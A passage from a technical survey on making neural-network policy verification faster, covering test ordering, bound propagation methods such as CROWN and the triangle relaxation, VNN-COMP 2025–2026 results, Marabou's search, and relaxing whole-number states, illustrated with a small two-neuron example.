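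The rule is much older than neural-network verification. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, a thesis on army training, traces the problem to the inspection of goods. In 1959, Price gave the expected cost of a series of tests that stops at the first failure, and proposed finding the cheapest order by trying every one, which for ten tests means more than 3.6 million orders. A year later, Mitten proved that sorting the tests by cost divided by the probability of rejection is enough. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of the research that followed, credits the result to a 1972 paper by Butterworth, but by Grieshop's account Mitten proved it earlier.

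The break-even rule can overstate the time a quick test saves, because the queries it rejects may take the exact solver less time than C. For reset from B to B, the solver can detect that x′ = 0 contradicts x′ ≥ 2 before splitting any ReLU. Suppose the queries that the 0.05-second test rejects would have taken the exact solver only 0.1 seconds each. The test then saves 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 seconds per query and takes 0.05 seconds to run, a net gain of 0.01 seconds, even though the average exact query may still take many seconds. Measuring the saving fairly requires running the exact solver on a sample of rejected queries as well.

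### Tests that overlap

The four tests are far from independent. The applicability test uses a subset of the constraints in the transition test without the policy, so whenever the applicability test fails, that transition test fails too. Similarly, if the selection test fails for a label, applicability under the policy fails for every operator with that label. Each test's value therefore depends on the share it rejects of the queries that earlier tests let through.

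If the 1-second test in the example above rejects half of all queries, but the 0.05-second test already rejects all of those, running both takes 0.05 + 0.4 × (1 + 10) = 4.45 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for the fast test alone. A test that rejects only 20% of all queries can still save time if the other tests miss all of those. If the 1-second test did this, it would reject half of the 40% still left, which again gives 2.45 seconds.

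With only two tests, comparing the ratios gives the right order even if the tests overlap. With three or more, sorting by the original shares can go wrong, because each test changes the mix of queries that reaches the next. The same problem arises when a database filters records by several conditions. In *The pipelined set cover problem*, Munagala, Babu and colleagues (2005) studied it for filters that may be correlated and describe finding the best order as NP-hard. According to Ünlüyurt, though, one approximation method keeps the expected computation within four times the minimum.

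The rejection rates also change during a run, as the search moves into other parts of the state space. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) addresses the same problem in continuous data streams. Its algorithm, A-Greedy, monitors the filters, including correlations between them, and reorders them as it runs. If the data stabilize, A-Greedy is guaranteed to reach an order whose processing time is within a small constant factor of the best, and in experiments it usually found the best order. Monitoring takes time, but counting how often each test fails would add almost nothing to the running time of a verifier whose exact queries last seconds. The expansion algorithm of Vinzent and colleagues, however, fixes its order in advance.

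For NP-hard ordering problems with four or five tests, a verifier can of course just try every order on a sample of queries.

### Tests that skip whole groups

A failed selection or applicability test disposes of several exact queries together. If N exact queries would otherwise have run, the test pays when

c < rNC.

A selection test that takes 5 seconds and fails one time in ten isn't worth running if a failure skips only one 10-second exact query, because it saves one second on average. If a failure skips six such queries, the test saves six seconds on average and is worth running. But N, the number of exact queries a failure skips, must include only those that the cheaper tests would have let through. For reset from B, a failed selection test skips three targets, but line 8 of the expansion algorithm would have ruled out two of them anyway.

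The selection test also contains the whole network, so it may take about as long as an exact query. If so, c and C cancel and the condition becomes rN > 1, so each selection test must eliminate more than one exact query on average. In the small system, half of the selection tests fail and each failure eliminates one query, so rN is 0.5, which is why the total rose from 6 to 9.

Vinzent and colleagues argue that the partial tests take less computation because their formulas are smaller. This is surely right for the tests without the network, but it is less certain for the selection test, because a formula with fewer constraints can cover a wider range of inputs. In group A, the guard of reset narrows x from the range 0 to 1 down to the single value 1. Without the guard, the solver has to consider the network on the whole range, which can leave more neurons undecided in a larger network.

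The order of tests in the expansion algorithm seems questionable. Lines 2 and 3 send queries containing the network to a solver before line 5 checks, without the network, whether any operator with that label is applicable. If none is, the selection test was unnecessary. A verifier could check applicability for all operators with the label first and run the selection test only if at least one is applicable. This would add no solver calls for labels that pass the selection test, since the algorithm runs those checks later anyway. For a label that fails it, the verifier would run up to 22 unnecessary small queries in the six-block example, but this adds relatively little time if the network query takes seconds.

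### What happened when the tests were switched on

The appendix of the technical report compares five configurations. The baseline is the fastest exact version from the main experiments, which uses neither selection tests nor applicability tests under the policy. The other four add, respectively:

- the relaxed applicability test under the policy
- the relaxed selection test
- both relaxed tests
- both tests in their relaxed and exact versions

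With large predicate sets, the extra tests could shorten the run, and the relaxed applicability test on its own was the most useful. With small predicate sets, the tests usually lengthened it. Vinzent and colleagues explain that tests containing the network take longer when the abstraction is coarse, and save too little work to make up for it.

A second reason is probably that merging groups can turn a failed selection test into a passed one, but never the reverse, because a policy that selects a label somewhere in a group also selects it somewhere in any larger group containing the first. The same holds for the test of applicability under the policy. On a coarse abstraction, these tests are slower and less likely to reject. A verifier that starts with few predicates and adds more could leave them off at first and switch them on once their measured failure rate justifies the time they take.

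The applicability test's success also makes sense, because the test includes the guard. It therefore covers fewer inputs than the selection test and rejects at least as much for any one operator. In Racetrack the two tests are the same, because each label has a single operator with no guard.

All five configurations included the tests that don't involve the network, so the comparison doesn't show how much those tests contribute. None of the configurations ran the selection test after the applicability check. Vinzent and colleagues present the run times as curves without summary figures, so the results support conclusions about the direction of the effect on run time for coarse and for fine abstractions, but not about the size of a typical speed-up.

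### Cheap ways to find a witness

No over-approximation can confirm that a transition exists. If a query is satisfiable, all four tests pass and the exact query still has to run, unless the verifier finds a witness some other way. To check a candidate witness, the verifier only has to evaluate the guard, the update and the target predicates on one concrete state and run the network once to see which label it picks. For stay from B to B, x = 2 is a witness because the stay output is 0.25, the reset output is 0, and the system remains at 2.

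The one-sided rule is reversed for these searches. Finding a witness settles the query, but finding none proves nothing unless the verifier has tried every state in the source. By the same break-even rule as before, a search that takes *a* seconds per query and finds a witness for a share *h* of queries saves time if *a* is less than *h* times the exact solver's average time on the queries where the search finds a witness.

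Random sampling is the simplest method. If 1% of the states in the source group are witnesses, 300 random states will include at least one about 95% of the time. The largest Transport network has 12 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and four outputs, so one evaluation takes 5,120 multiplications and 300 evaluations take about 1.5 million, far less work than a solver query that lasts seconds. But if only one state in a million is a witness, 300 samples will almost certainly find none.

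When the transition test without the policy passes, the solver can return a state that satisfies it, which is a better first candidate. This state lies in the source, meets the guard and leads to the target, so one evaluation of the network is enough to check whether the policy picks the right label there. For stay from B to B, any state the solver returns is a witness. For reset from B to A, the solver returns 2 or 3, but the policy picks stay in both, so the exact query has to run. Witnesses from earlier, coarser abstractions can also serve as candidates.

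Researchers developed adversarial attacks to find small changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer, typically by following the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. Marzari and colleagues point out that proving a policy safe in a small region around a state can amount to proving that no such attack succeeds there. For a transition test, the attack would look for a state in the source group where the desired label has the largest output. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues planned to add this to PPA. The verifier would skip the solver call if the attack found a solution, and make the call otherwise.

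Whole-number states complicate this plan. In the small network, an attack on the reset label that starts at x = 2.1 would follow the rising output to x = 2.5, where reset reaches 0.5 and beats stay. But 2.5 is not a state of the system, and the policy chooses stay at both neighbouring whole numbers. An attack therefore has to round its result and check the policy's choice again at the rounded state, along with the guard and the target predicates. A verifier that accepted the unrounded result would keep a transition that doesn't exist and risk a false alarm.

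The 2023 verifier uses a quick search of this kind for whole runs. When the abstraction contains an unsafe path, the verifier must check whether a real run follows it. Vinzent and colleagues use a solver to find one concrete run that follows the path's operators from a start state to an unsafe state. They leave the network out of the formula, which would otherwise need a copy of it for every step. They then evaluate the policy on each state of that run. If it picks the required label every time, this proves the policy unsafe. If it doesn't, the policy might still follow another run along this path, but the verifier adds predicates and continues. They prove that this always reaches a definite answer in finitely many rounds, because every round splits at least one group of states and there are finitely many states.

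In Transport, where one step is enough to reach an unsafe state, this verifier found it in 1.3, 63.7 and 1.4 seconds for the networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons per layer. The policy rejected the candidate run in 3, 20 and 2 rounds, respectively. Bounded model checking with Z3 was far slower on the first two networks and found nothing for the third. The two verifiers differ in other ways, so the speedup can't all be attributed to the quick check. The check was less effective when the unsafe run was longer. For one 8-puzzle policy with a four-step unsafe run, the 2023 verifier took 8,039 seconds, whereas nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker working on an encoding of the network, took 811 with its fastest method.

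## When do bounds on the network's outputs settle a query?

A verifier can refute many network queries without calling a solver. From the range of each input in the source group, it calculates a range for every neuron and then an upper limit on each output. If the upper limit on reset is below the value of stay, the policy never picks reset in that group, so every transition test for reset from that group is unsatisfiable. The ranges may be too wide, but they contain every value the network can produce, so this is another over-approximation.

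In the small system, the test without the policy leaves three pairs for reset: A→A, B→A and C→A. Even the crudest bounds settle A→A and C→A, but the methods differ on B→A.

### Intervals

Interval propagation replaces each number in the network's computation with a lower and an upper bound. It computes the upper bound of a weighted sum from the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0).

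In C, x runs from 4 to 5, so h1 lies between 2 and 3 and h2 between 3 and 5. The reset output h1 − h2 is therefore at most 3 − 3 = 0. In A, both neurons output 0, so the reset output is also 0. Both upper bounds are below 0.25, so they rule out two of the three pairs without any search.

In B, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on reset is 1, which does not settle the query. Reset could reach 1 only if h1 were 1 and h2 were 0 at the same x, but h1 is 1 only at x = 3 and h2 is 0 only up to x = 2.5. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, even though both depend on x. For the same reason, the upper bound in C is 0 when the true maximum is −1, but there it does no harm.

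The calculation takes two multiplications per weight, or about 10,000 for the largest Transport network. If it takes 10 microseconds and an exact query takes a second, then by the break-even rule, running it first saves time overall as long as it refutes more than one query in 100,000.

Bounds can also prove that a transition exists, which the four tests cut from the exact query cannot do. Since the output for reset is below 0.25 throughout A, the policy picks stay in every state of A. Any state of A from which stay leads back to A is then a witness, and the test without the policy has already produced one. The same holds for C. Marzari and colleagues describe this reasoning for bad outputs, where the policy certainly violates the property if the whole computed range lies inside the bad set.

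For the complete abstraction, the test without the policy leaves six network queries, and intervals settle four of them. Evaluating the network at x = 2 settles the stay query from B, so only the query for reset from B to A remains. The saving is smaller in forward search, which expands only B and never makes the four queries that intervals settle.

### Bounding the difference between two outputs

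Separate ranges for two outputs can overlap even when one output is always larger. Suppose the stay output were h1 + 0.25. In B it would range from 0.25 to 1.25, which overlaps with the range of reset, −1 to 1. But h1 cancels in stay minus reset, leaving h2 + 0.25, which is never below 0.25. A verifier should therefore bound the difference directly. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) does this by adding a linear layer that computes the margin between one output and each of the others.

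One rival that beats a label everywhere in a group is enough to refute the claim that the label wins somewhere in it. A robustness proof for an image classifier needs more, because the correct class has to beat every other class on every permitted input. But a label can also lose everywhere by losing to one rival in half of the group and to another in the rest. Bounds on the difference between the label's output and a single rival's output miss such cases.

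### Linear bounds

Symbolic methods keep each bound as a linear expression in the inputs and substitute the input ranges only at the end. In C, both neurons are active, so reset equals (x − 2) − (2x − 5) = 3 − x. This gives an upper bound of −1 on C, which is the exact maximum.

An undecided neuron needs a straight line below its ReLU and another above it. In B, h1 is exactly x − 2, but h2 is undecided. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line α(2x − 5) never lies above h2. Two choices are common:

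- With α = 0, h2 ≥ 0, so reset ≤ x − 2, which is at most 1.
- With α = 1, h2 ≥ 2x − 5, so reset ≤ 3 − x, which is also at most 1.

Neither line improves on intervals here.

The approach comes from program analysis. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Cousot and Halbwachs introduced polyhedra (regions described by linear constraints) to that field in 1978, and Singh and colleagues later limited the number of constraints to make polyhedra practical for neural networks. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods of this kind, keep one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron.

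A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. In B, with slope α, reset is at most (x − 2) − α(2x − 5). This expression equals α at x = 2 and 1 − α at x = 3, so the cap is the larger of the two. The cap is smallest when α = ½, where it equals 0.5.

Linear bounds take more computation than interval bounds because the verifier substitutes each layer's expressions into those of the next, which means multiplying weight matrices. For the largest Transport network, this takes about 137,000 multiplications, as many as running the network 27 times. Optimizing the slopes repeats much of that work at every step, but a few dozen steps still take only several million multiplications.

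### The triangle relaxation

A linear program can use both lower lines at once. Suppose the weighted sum z of an undecided neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The triangle relaxation replaces h = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of h against z, the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU over this range. For h2 in B, l = −1 and u = 1, so the third inequality becomes h2 ≤ x − 2. Maximizing (x − 2) − h2 under these constraints gives 0.5, at x = 2.5 and h2 = 0.

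The following table compares the caps on reset. The column for a single line uses h2 ≥ 0 wherever h2 is undecided.

| Source group | True maximum for real x | Intervals | Single lower line | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A and B merged | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| All states, no predicates | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

With the best slope for h2, linear bounds give the same caps as the triangle in all five rows.

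The query from B to A remains open under every method, and no better bound on real inputs would help, because the network outputs 0.5 at x = 2.5. If we raise the stay output to 0.75, the policy makes the same choices, but the linear program now refutes the query. Intervals and the single line still leave it open because they only cap the network's output at 1.

Once A and B merge, the linear program fails even at 0.75, because its cap rises to 0.83. Removing a predicate therefore leaves more neurons undecided and loosens the relaxation of each one. The area of the triangle is −ul/2, which for h2 is 0.5 in B, 2.5 in the merged group and 12.5 over all states.

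Another advantage of linear programs for policy queries is that they accept any linear constraint. If x and y both range from 0 to 5, the predicate x ≥ y does not narrow either range, so simple intervals cannot represent it, while a linear program can use it along with the guard and all the comparisons between outputs. But each program takes far longer to solve than an interval pass, and also computing the tightest range for every neuron requires up to two programs per neuron, or up to 256 for the largest policies.

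### How bounds fix neurons

Bounds that don't settle the query can still simplify it by fixing some neurons as active or inactive. In B they fix h1 but not h2, so the verifier can replace the if-then-else of h1 with h1 = x − 2. In a deeper network, fixing neurons in one layer tightens the ranges in the next, which may fix more neurons there. Vinzent and colleagues also pass these fixed cases to Z3 to simplify its exact queries.

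Information can travel backwards from the output as well. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, give a simple instance: if a neuron's output is at most 5, its weighted sum is at most 5 too, even if the earlier bound was 7. In the small network with stay at 0.75, this kind of reasoning refutes the query from B without a linear program:

1. For reset to win, h1 − h2 must exceed 0.75. Since h2 is at least 0, h1 must exceed 0.75, so x > 2.75.
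2. The weighted sum 2x − 5 is then above 0.5, which fixes h2 as active and makes it larger than 0.5.
3. h1 would now have to exceed 1.25, but its maximum in B is 1.

With stay back at 0.25, the same steps narrow x to between 2.25 and 2.875 and then barely narrow it further. No whole number lies in that range, so a verifier that also rounded its bounds to whole numbers would settle the original query.

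### Alternating bounds and splits

A complete verifier, which always reaches an answer if given enough time, combines bounds with case splits. Isac and colleagues describe the basic loop for solvers that use linear programming. The solver first drops the ReLU conditions and solves what remains. If this has no solution, neither does the query. If the solution satisfies every ReLU condition, the query is satisfiable. Otherwise, the solver picks a neuron, splits the query into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and repeats the process on both. Between these steps, it tightens the bounds to fix as many neurons as it can as active or inactive.

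Verifiers can also split the input region. With stay at 0.75, halving B lets intervals refute the query:

| Range of x | Cap on reset from intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 1 | split at 2.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.5 | refuted |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1 | split at 2.75 |
| 2.5 to 2.75 | 0.75 | refuted |
| 2.75 to 3 | 0.5 | refuted |

A cap of exactly 0.75 is enough because reset is chosen only if its output exceeds stay's. The verifier needed five interval passes, but a single linear program would have been enough. Which method is faster depends on how long each pass and the linear program take. In larger networks, the number of pieces can grow very quickly if the bounds are loose.

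Input splitting works best with few inputs, because the number of pieces needed to make every side of a region short grows exponentially with the number of inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Input splits usually cut the range of one variable at a time. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) allows cuts along any hyperplane, so a split can use any linear condition on the inputs. A neuron in the first hidden layer changes phase along a hyperplane, so splitting on that neuron is the same as cutting the input region there. In the small network, for example, splitting on h2 is the same as cutting B at x = 2.5.

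Graphics processors (GPUs) have led verifiers to favor bounds that take less computation, and to use more splits. Linear bounds consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process a large batch of subregions together. The method β-CROWN builds the conditions from neuron splits directly into these bounds, so the verifier doesn't have to call a linear-programming solver for each subquery. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines optimized slopes with this treatment of splits. It can also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove false solutions, and it uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

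### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, gives the best public evidence on how these methods compare. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN included Clip-and-Verify, which uses bounds to discard the parts of a region that cannot contain a solution. In its developers' tests, this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on proofs that a neural controller is stable.

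α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,279. PyRAT followed with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as in the previous year, that the best tools combine linear bounds on a GPU with branch and bound.

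The most useful entrant for judging bounds on their own finished ninth. SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline, first runs an adversarial attack to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it computes CROWN and then α-CROWN bounds, and it never splits. This table shows how many of the true properties it could prove on six benchmarks for which other tools settled every instance:

| Benchmark | True properties | Proved by bounds alone |
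|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 121 | 120 |
| Handwritten digits under realistic distortions | 64 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 139 | 54 |
| Sentence classification | 418 | 161 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 59 | 14 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 6 | 0 |

The sentence classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, as many as the largest policies of Vinzent and colleagues, and bounds alone proved 39% of their true properties. The certificate benchmark has only six true properties, but its queries may be the closest to those of a coarse abstraction, because they cover the entire state space rather than a small region around one input. Bounds alone proved none of the six, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck settled all 12 instances. This fits the pattern in the small system, where the caps get looser as the source group gets wider.

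Using bounds without splitting, SuperSimple proved 544 properties over the whole regular track, a little over a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. That share understates what bounds can do on ordinary queries, because the designers of several benchmarks deliberately removed instances that plain CROWN could prove. The attack did much better, finding 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182. These results suggest running both the bounds and the attack before the exact query when verifying a policy.

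Another benchmark tests the effect of undecided neurons directly. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer neurons with a fixed state. On a mix of original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 true properties, whereas α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all of them. Since rewriting preserves the function, the change in difficulty comes from how the network represents it.

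Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex, and ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. These include the property about distant, slower intruders on all 45 networks; Reluplex timed out on four of those networks in 2017. Hardware accounts for some of the difference. Four tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Solving time is still exponential in the worst case, but formulas of this size no longer trigger it.

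### Fewer binary variables

Mixed-integer programs describe each undecided ReLU with a binary variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues show that some neurons do not need this variable. They start from the identity ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. Whether the absolute value causes difficulty depends on the sign of its coefficient in the objective.

In the merged group of A and B, both neurons are undecided, and the solver maximizes reset = h1 − h2. The term for h2 contains −|z2|/2. The solver can replace |z2| with a variable that must be at least z2 and at least −z2, because maximizing pushes that variable down to its true value. The term for h1 contains +|z1|/2, and maximizing would push the corresponding variable up without limit, so h1 needs a binary variable. The standard encoding uses two binary variables here, and this one uses one. In B, h1 is fixed, so no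 binary variable remains, which is why the triangle relaxation gave the exact maximum of 0.5 there.

The saving applies only to the last hidden layer, where it halves the number of binary variables. For a policy with two layers of 64 undecided neurons, the total would fall from 128 to about 96. Xu and colleagues prove that complete verification cannot use fewer binary variables in the earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, extends the idea by treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last. This produces tighter bounds for that layer, which then fix neurons in later layers.

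Xu and colleagues report these reductions for LayerABS, each of which is the largest across their benchmarks:

| Compared with | Timeout rate lower by up to | Verification time lower by up to |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify (mixed-integer programming) | 22% | 58.3% |
| Marabou | 53% | 74.5% |
| β-CROWN | 40% | 66.7% |

Without the layer-by-layer tightening, the new encoding cut verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard mixed-integer program, so a good part of the gain over other tools seems to come from the tightening. LayerABS did not take part in VNN-COMP 2026, and the comparison with β-CROWN does not show how it would perform against the current α,β-CROWN.

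The halving also applies to only one optimized quantity at a time. A transition test compares the winning label with every other label, so a policy verifier with four labels would have to bound three differences separately or lose some of the saving.

### Learning from refuted cases

A solver can also avoid work by recording why a case failed. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, Gokavarapu (2025) proposes a design that uses linear relaxations as far as possible. It applies exact ReLU conditions only when the relaxation is inconclusive, and only to a selected set of undecided neurons. Each refutation comes with a certificate, a list of weights under which the linear constraints add up to an obvious contradiction.

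For B with stay at 0.75, such a certificate is short. Adding half of h2 ≥ 0 to half of h2 ≥ 2x − 5 gives h2 ≥ x − 2.5, so reset is at most 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.75. The same halves appear in the best slope for α-CROWN. Finding the certificate required an optimization, but checking it requires only addition.

Refuted cases can also provide lemmas for other branches. In the merged group, assuming that h1 is inactive makes reset at most 0, which is a contradiction, so the verifier can record that h1 must be active and use this in every other branch of the same query. Gokavarapu proves that the method never accepts a false claim and that it is complete if the splitting is exhaustive. The paper outlines an experimental protocol but contains no performance results, so the size of any speed-up is unknown. NeuralSAT already learns from conflicts in a similar way, and its competition results show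 that the general approach can work, though not how much the learning contributes.

### What policy verifiers have used so far

Policy predicate abstraction already uses some of these techniques through the solver Marabou, which propagates symbolic intervals, fixes neurons and splits the rest. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, a later paper from Saarland University, still describes Marabou as the solver for neural policies. Vinzent and colleagues did not report how many transition tests the bounds alone settled, and left other methods of network analysis to future work. Because Marabou computes bounds inside every call, a separate interval test would save less time than one would estimate from the average query time. It would help mainly by avoiding the call itself and by settling all the operators and targets for a label together.

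*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses bounds to verify policies that choose actions at random. It uses mixed-integer programming to compute the lowest and highest probability of each action within an abstract state, and splits abstract states into smaller ones. The resulting model covers whole runs.

The evidence for α,β-CROWN as a general verifier and for LayerABS comes from queries about a single pass through a network. Some of the competition's networks include the dynamics of a control system, and proofs for such systems rely heavily on bounds. But none of the results above comes from running these tools on the thousands of related queries that predicate abstraction produces.

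Most of the queries could be written in the competition's specification format. Once the verifier substitutes the update into the target predicates, a transition test has only linear constraints on the network's inputs and comparisons between its outputs. The older format could not express general linear constraints, but a new version released in 2026 can. The time it takes to start a tool is a more practical obstacle. Ladner and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds for the others. At 5.6 seconds per test, startup alone would take more than 15 hours for 10,000 transition tests. A policy verifier would need to keep the tool running and send it queries in batches, which would also make better use of the GPU.

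## What is gained by letting whole-number variables take fractional values?

Bounds settle every network query about the small system except whether reset can lead from B to A. That transition is impossible only because x must be a whole number, so a verifier has to handle the ReLUs and the whole-number constraint together to rule it out.

Z3 can handle whole-number variables, but it is slow on neural networks. Solvers built for neural networks handle ReLUs much better, but they require every variable to be real. Continuous relaxation makes the query fit such a solver by keeping every constraint of the transition test but letting the state variables, before and after the step, take any real value in their ranges. Every whole-number solution is also a real solution, so if the relaxed query has no solution, the exact query has none either.

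Vinzent and colleagues send their relaxed queries to Marabou, which decides whether a ReLU network has a real-valued input and output that satisfy a conjunction of linear constraints. All of their relaxed tests have this form, including the selection and applicability tests.

Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the relaxation also turns the remaining problem from an integer program into a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Integer programming is NP-hard even without a network.

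### How Marabou searches for a solution

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, the 2017 solver that first handled the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a table of equations in which some variables, called basic, depend on the others. It changes the other variables and recomputes the basic ones. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex swaps its role with that of another variable, a step called a pivot, and then moves it back within its bounds. If no other variable can move in the direction needed, the constraints have no solution.

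Katz and colleagues added ReLUs by giving each neuron two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output. The solver may violate the ReLU link between them for a while, just as simplex may violate a bound, and repairs it later. One possible run on the relaxed query from B to A looks like this:

| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | Reset | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the linear constraints | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | h2 should be 1 |
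| Lower z2 to match h2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | h1 should be 0.5 |
| Lower h1 to match z1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The second step needs a pivot. Since z2 = 2x − 5 depends on x, the solver rewrites the equation as x = (z2 + 5)/2 and sets z2 to 0, which makes x equal to 2.5. The solver reaches a correct solution without splitting any neuron into an active and an inactive case. It splits only when repairs don't lead to a solution, which is why this approach is called lazy. Kuper and colleagues attribute Reluplex's speed to this laziness, which is possible only because the solver has a built-in ReLU constraint instead of encoding each ReLU as an "or".

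Between splits, Marabou tightens bounds to fix more neurons as active or inactive. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses the term "theory lemma" for a step that derives a tighter bound on one variable of a ReLU from a tighter bound on another.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes several changes made to Marabou since the 2022 experiments. Its new default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying their ReLU constraints. In the run above, this total falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. DeepSoI searches, partly at random, for a point where the total is 0, and if it has to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also computes DeepPoly or CROWN bounds by default whenever the search reaches a new case. It now splits by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding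 equations, which cut the running time of its simplex engine by more than half.

Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 MB, down from 604 MB. In 2026, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* compared a new rule for choosing which neurons to split with two that Marabou already had. A repeat of the 2022 experiments would therefore probably spend much less time on the relaxed queries, although none of these measurements used policy predicate abstraction.

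### Tightening predicates before relaxing them

The verifier should rewrite "not x ≥ 4" as x ≤ 3 before it relaxes x, because a real x below 4 could be 3.9. If it relaxed x first, B would cover all real values from 2 up to 4, and the relaxed query could have more false solutions.

Suppose the only predicate is x ≥ 3, so the states that violate it are 0, 1 and 2. If the constraint for this group is x ≤ 2, the reset output is always 0, and the relaxed test proves that the policy never picks reset there. If the constraint is x < 3, the group also contains x = 2.5, and the relaxed test wrongly allows reset. In the other group, where x ≥ 3, the reset output never rises above 0. Tightening x < 3 to x ≤ 2 leaves a gap between the two groups that contains the values between 2.25 and 2.75, where the policy would pick reset.

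The same rewriting works for any inequality with whole-number coefficients. For instance, the negation of x ≥ y becomes x ≤ y − 1. Rewriting can also tighten predicates and guards that aren't negated. For example, 2x ≥ 5 means x ≥ 3 when x is a whole number.

Equations are harder to handle because the negation of x = 7 is "x ≤ 6 or x ≥ 8", which isn't a conjunction of linear constraints. In 2021, Vinzent and colleagues restricted predicates to inequalities so that every negation is also a single inequality. This loses no precision, since x = 7 holds exactly when x ≥ 7 is true and x ≥ 8 is false.

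### Settling the pair from B to A

After tightening, the relaxed query has 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, and Marabou may return x = 2.5, where reset outputs 0.5 and stay outputs 0.25. This isn't a state of the system. Any whole-number solution must have x ≤ 2 or x ≥ 3, so the verifier can try these two cases separately:

| Call | Range of x | Highest reset output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 0.5 | solution at x = 2.5 |
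| 2 | x ≥ 3, so only 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | no solution |
| 3 | x ≤ 2, so only 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | no solution |

Both cases fail because stay outputs 0.25, so the transition from B to A does not exist, which completes the safety proof.

A verifier that accepted the answer to the first call would keep the transition, and the proof would fail even though the policy is safe.

Splitting on a whole-number variable differs from the splits that network verifiers normally make. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a branch and bound in which each split fixes a neuron as active or inactive, which makes that neuron's relaxation exact. Such splits could never refute the query from B to A, because x = 2.5 satisfies every ReLU exactly. Cutting the range of x at 2.5 wouldn't help either, since each half would still contain real-valued solutions.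 Splitting into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 works because it discards the values between 2 and 3.

Adding the predicate x ≥ 3 would have the same effect. It divides B into {2} and {3}, and the relaxed test then refutes reset from both. However, a new predicate applies to the whole abstraction and can increase the number of pairs in later queries, while a split inside one query lasts only for that query.

### Three ways to continue after a relaxed "yes"

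If Marabou's solution consists of whole numbers, it is a witness that the transition exists. The verifier has to check only the variables before the step, because updates are linear expressions with whole-number coefficients and therefore produce whole numbers from whole numbers. Vinzent and colleagues expect the first solution to typically contain fractions, and they implemented three ways to continue when it does.

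The simplest is to send the exact query to Z3, which then starts from the beginning, with an if-then-else for every hidden neuron.

Alternatively, the verifier can pass Z3 a list of the neurons that Marabou's bounds have fixed, such as h1 in B. This simplification is sound because the relaxed query covers every whole-number state of the exact query, so a neuron that is active throughout the relaxed query's region is also active throughout the exact query's. The bounds must hold for the whole query, however, because a neuron that Marabou has fixed in one case of a split may behave differently in the other.

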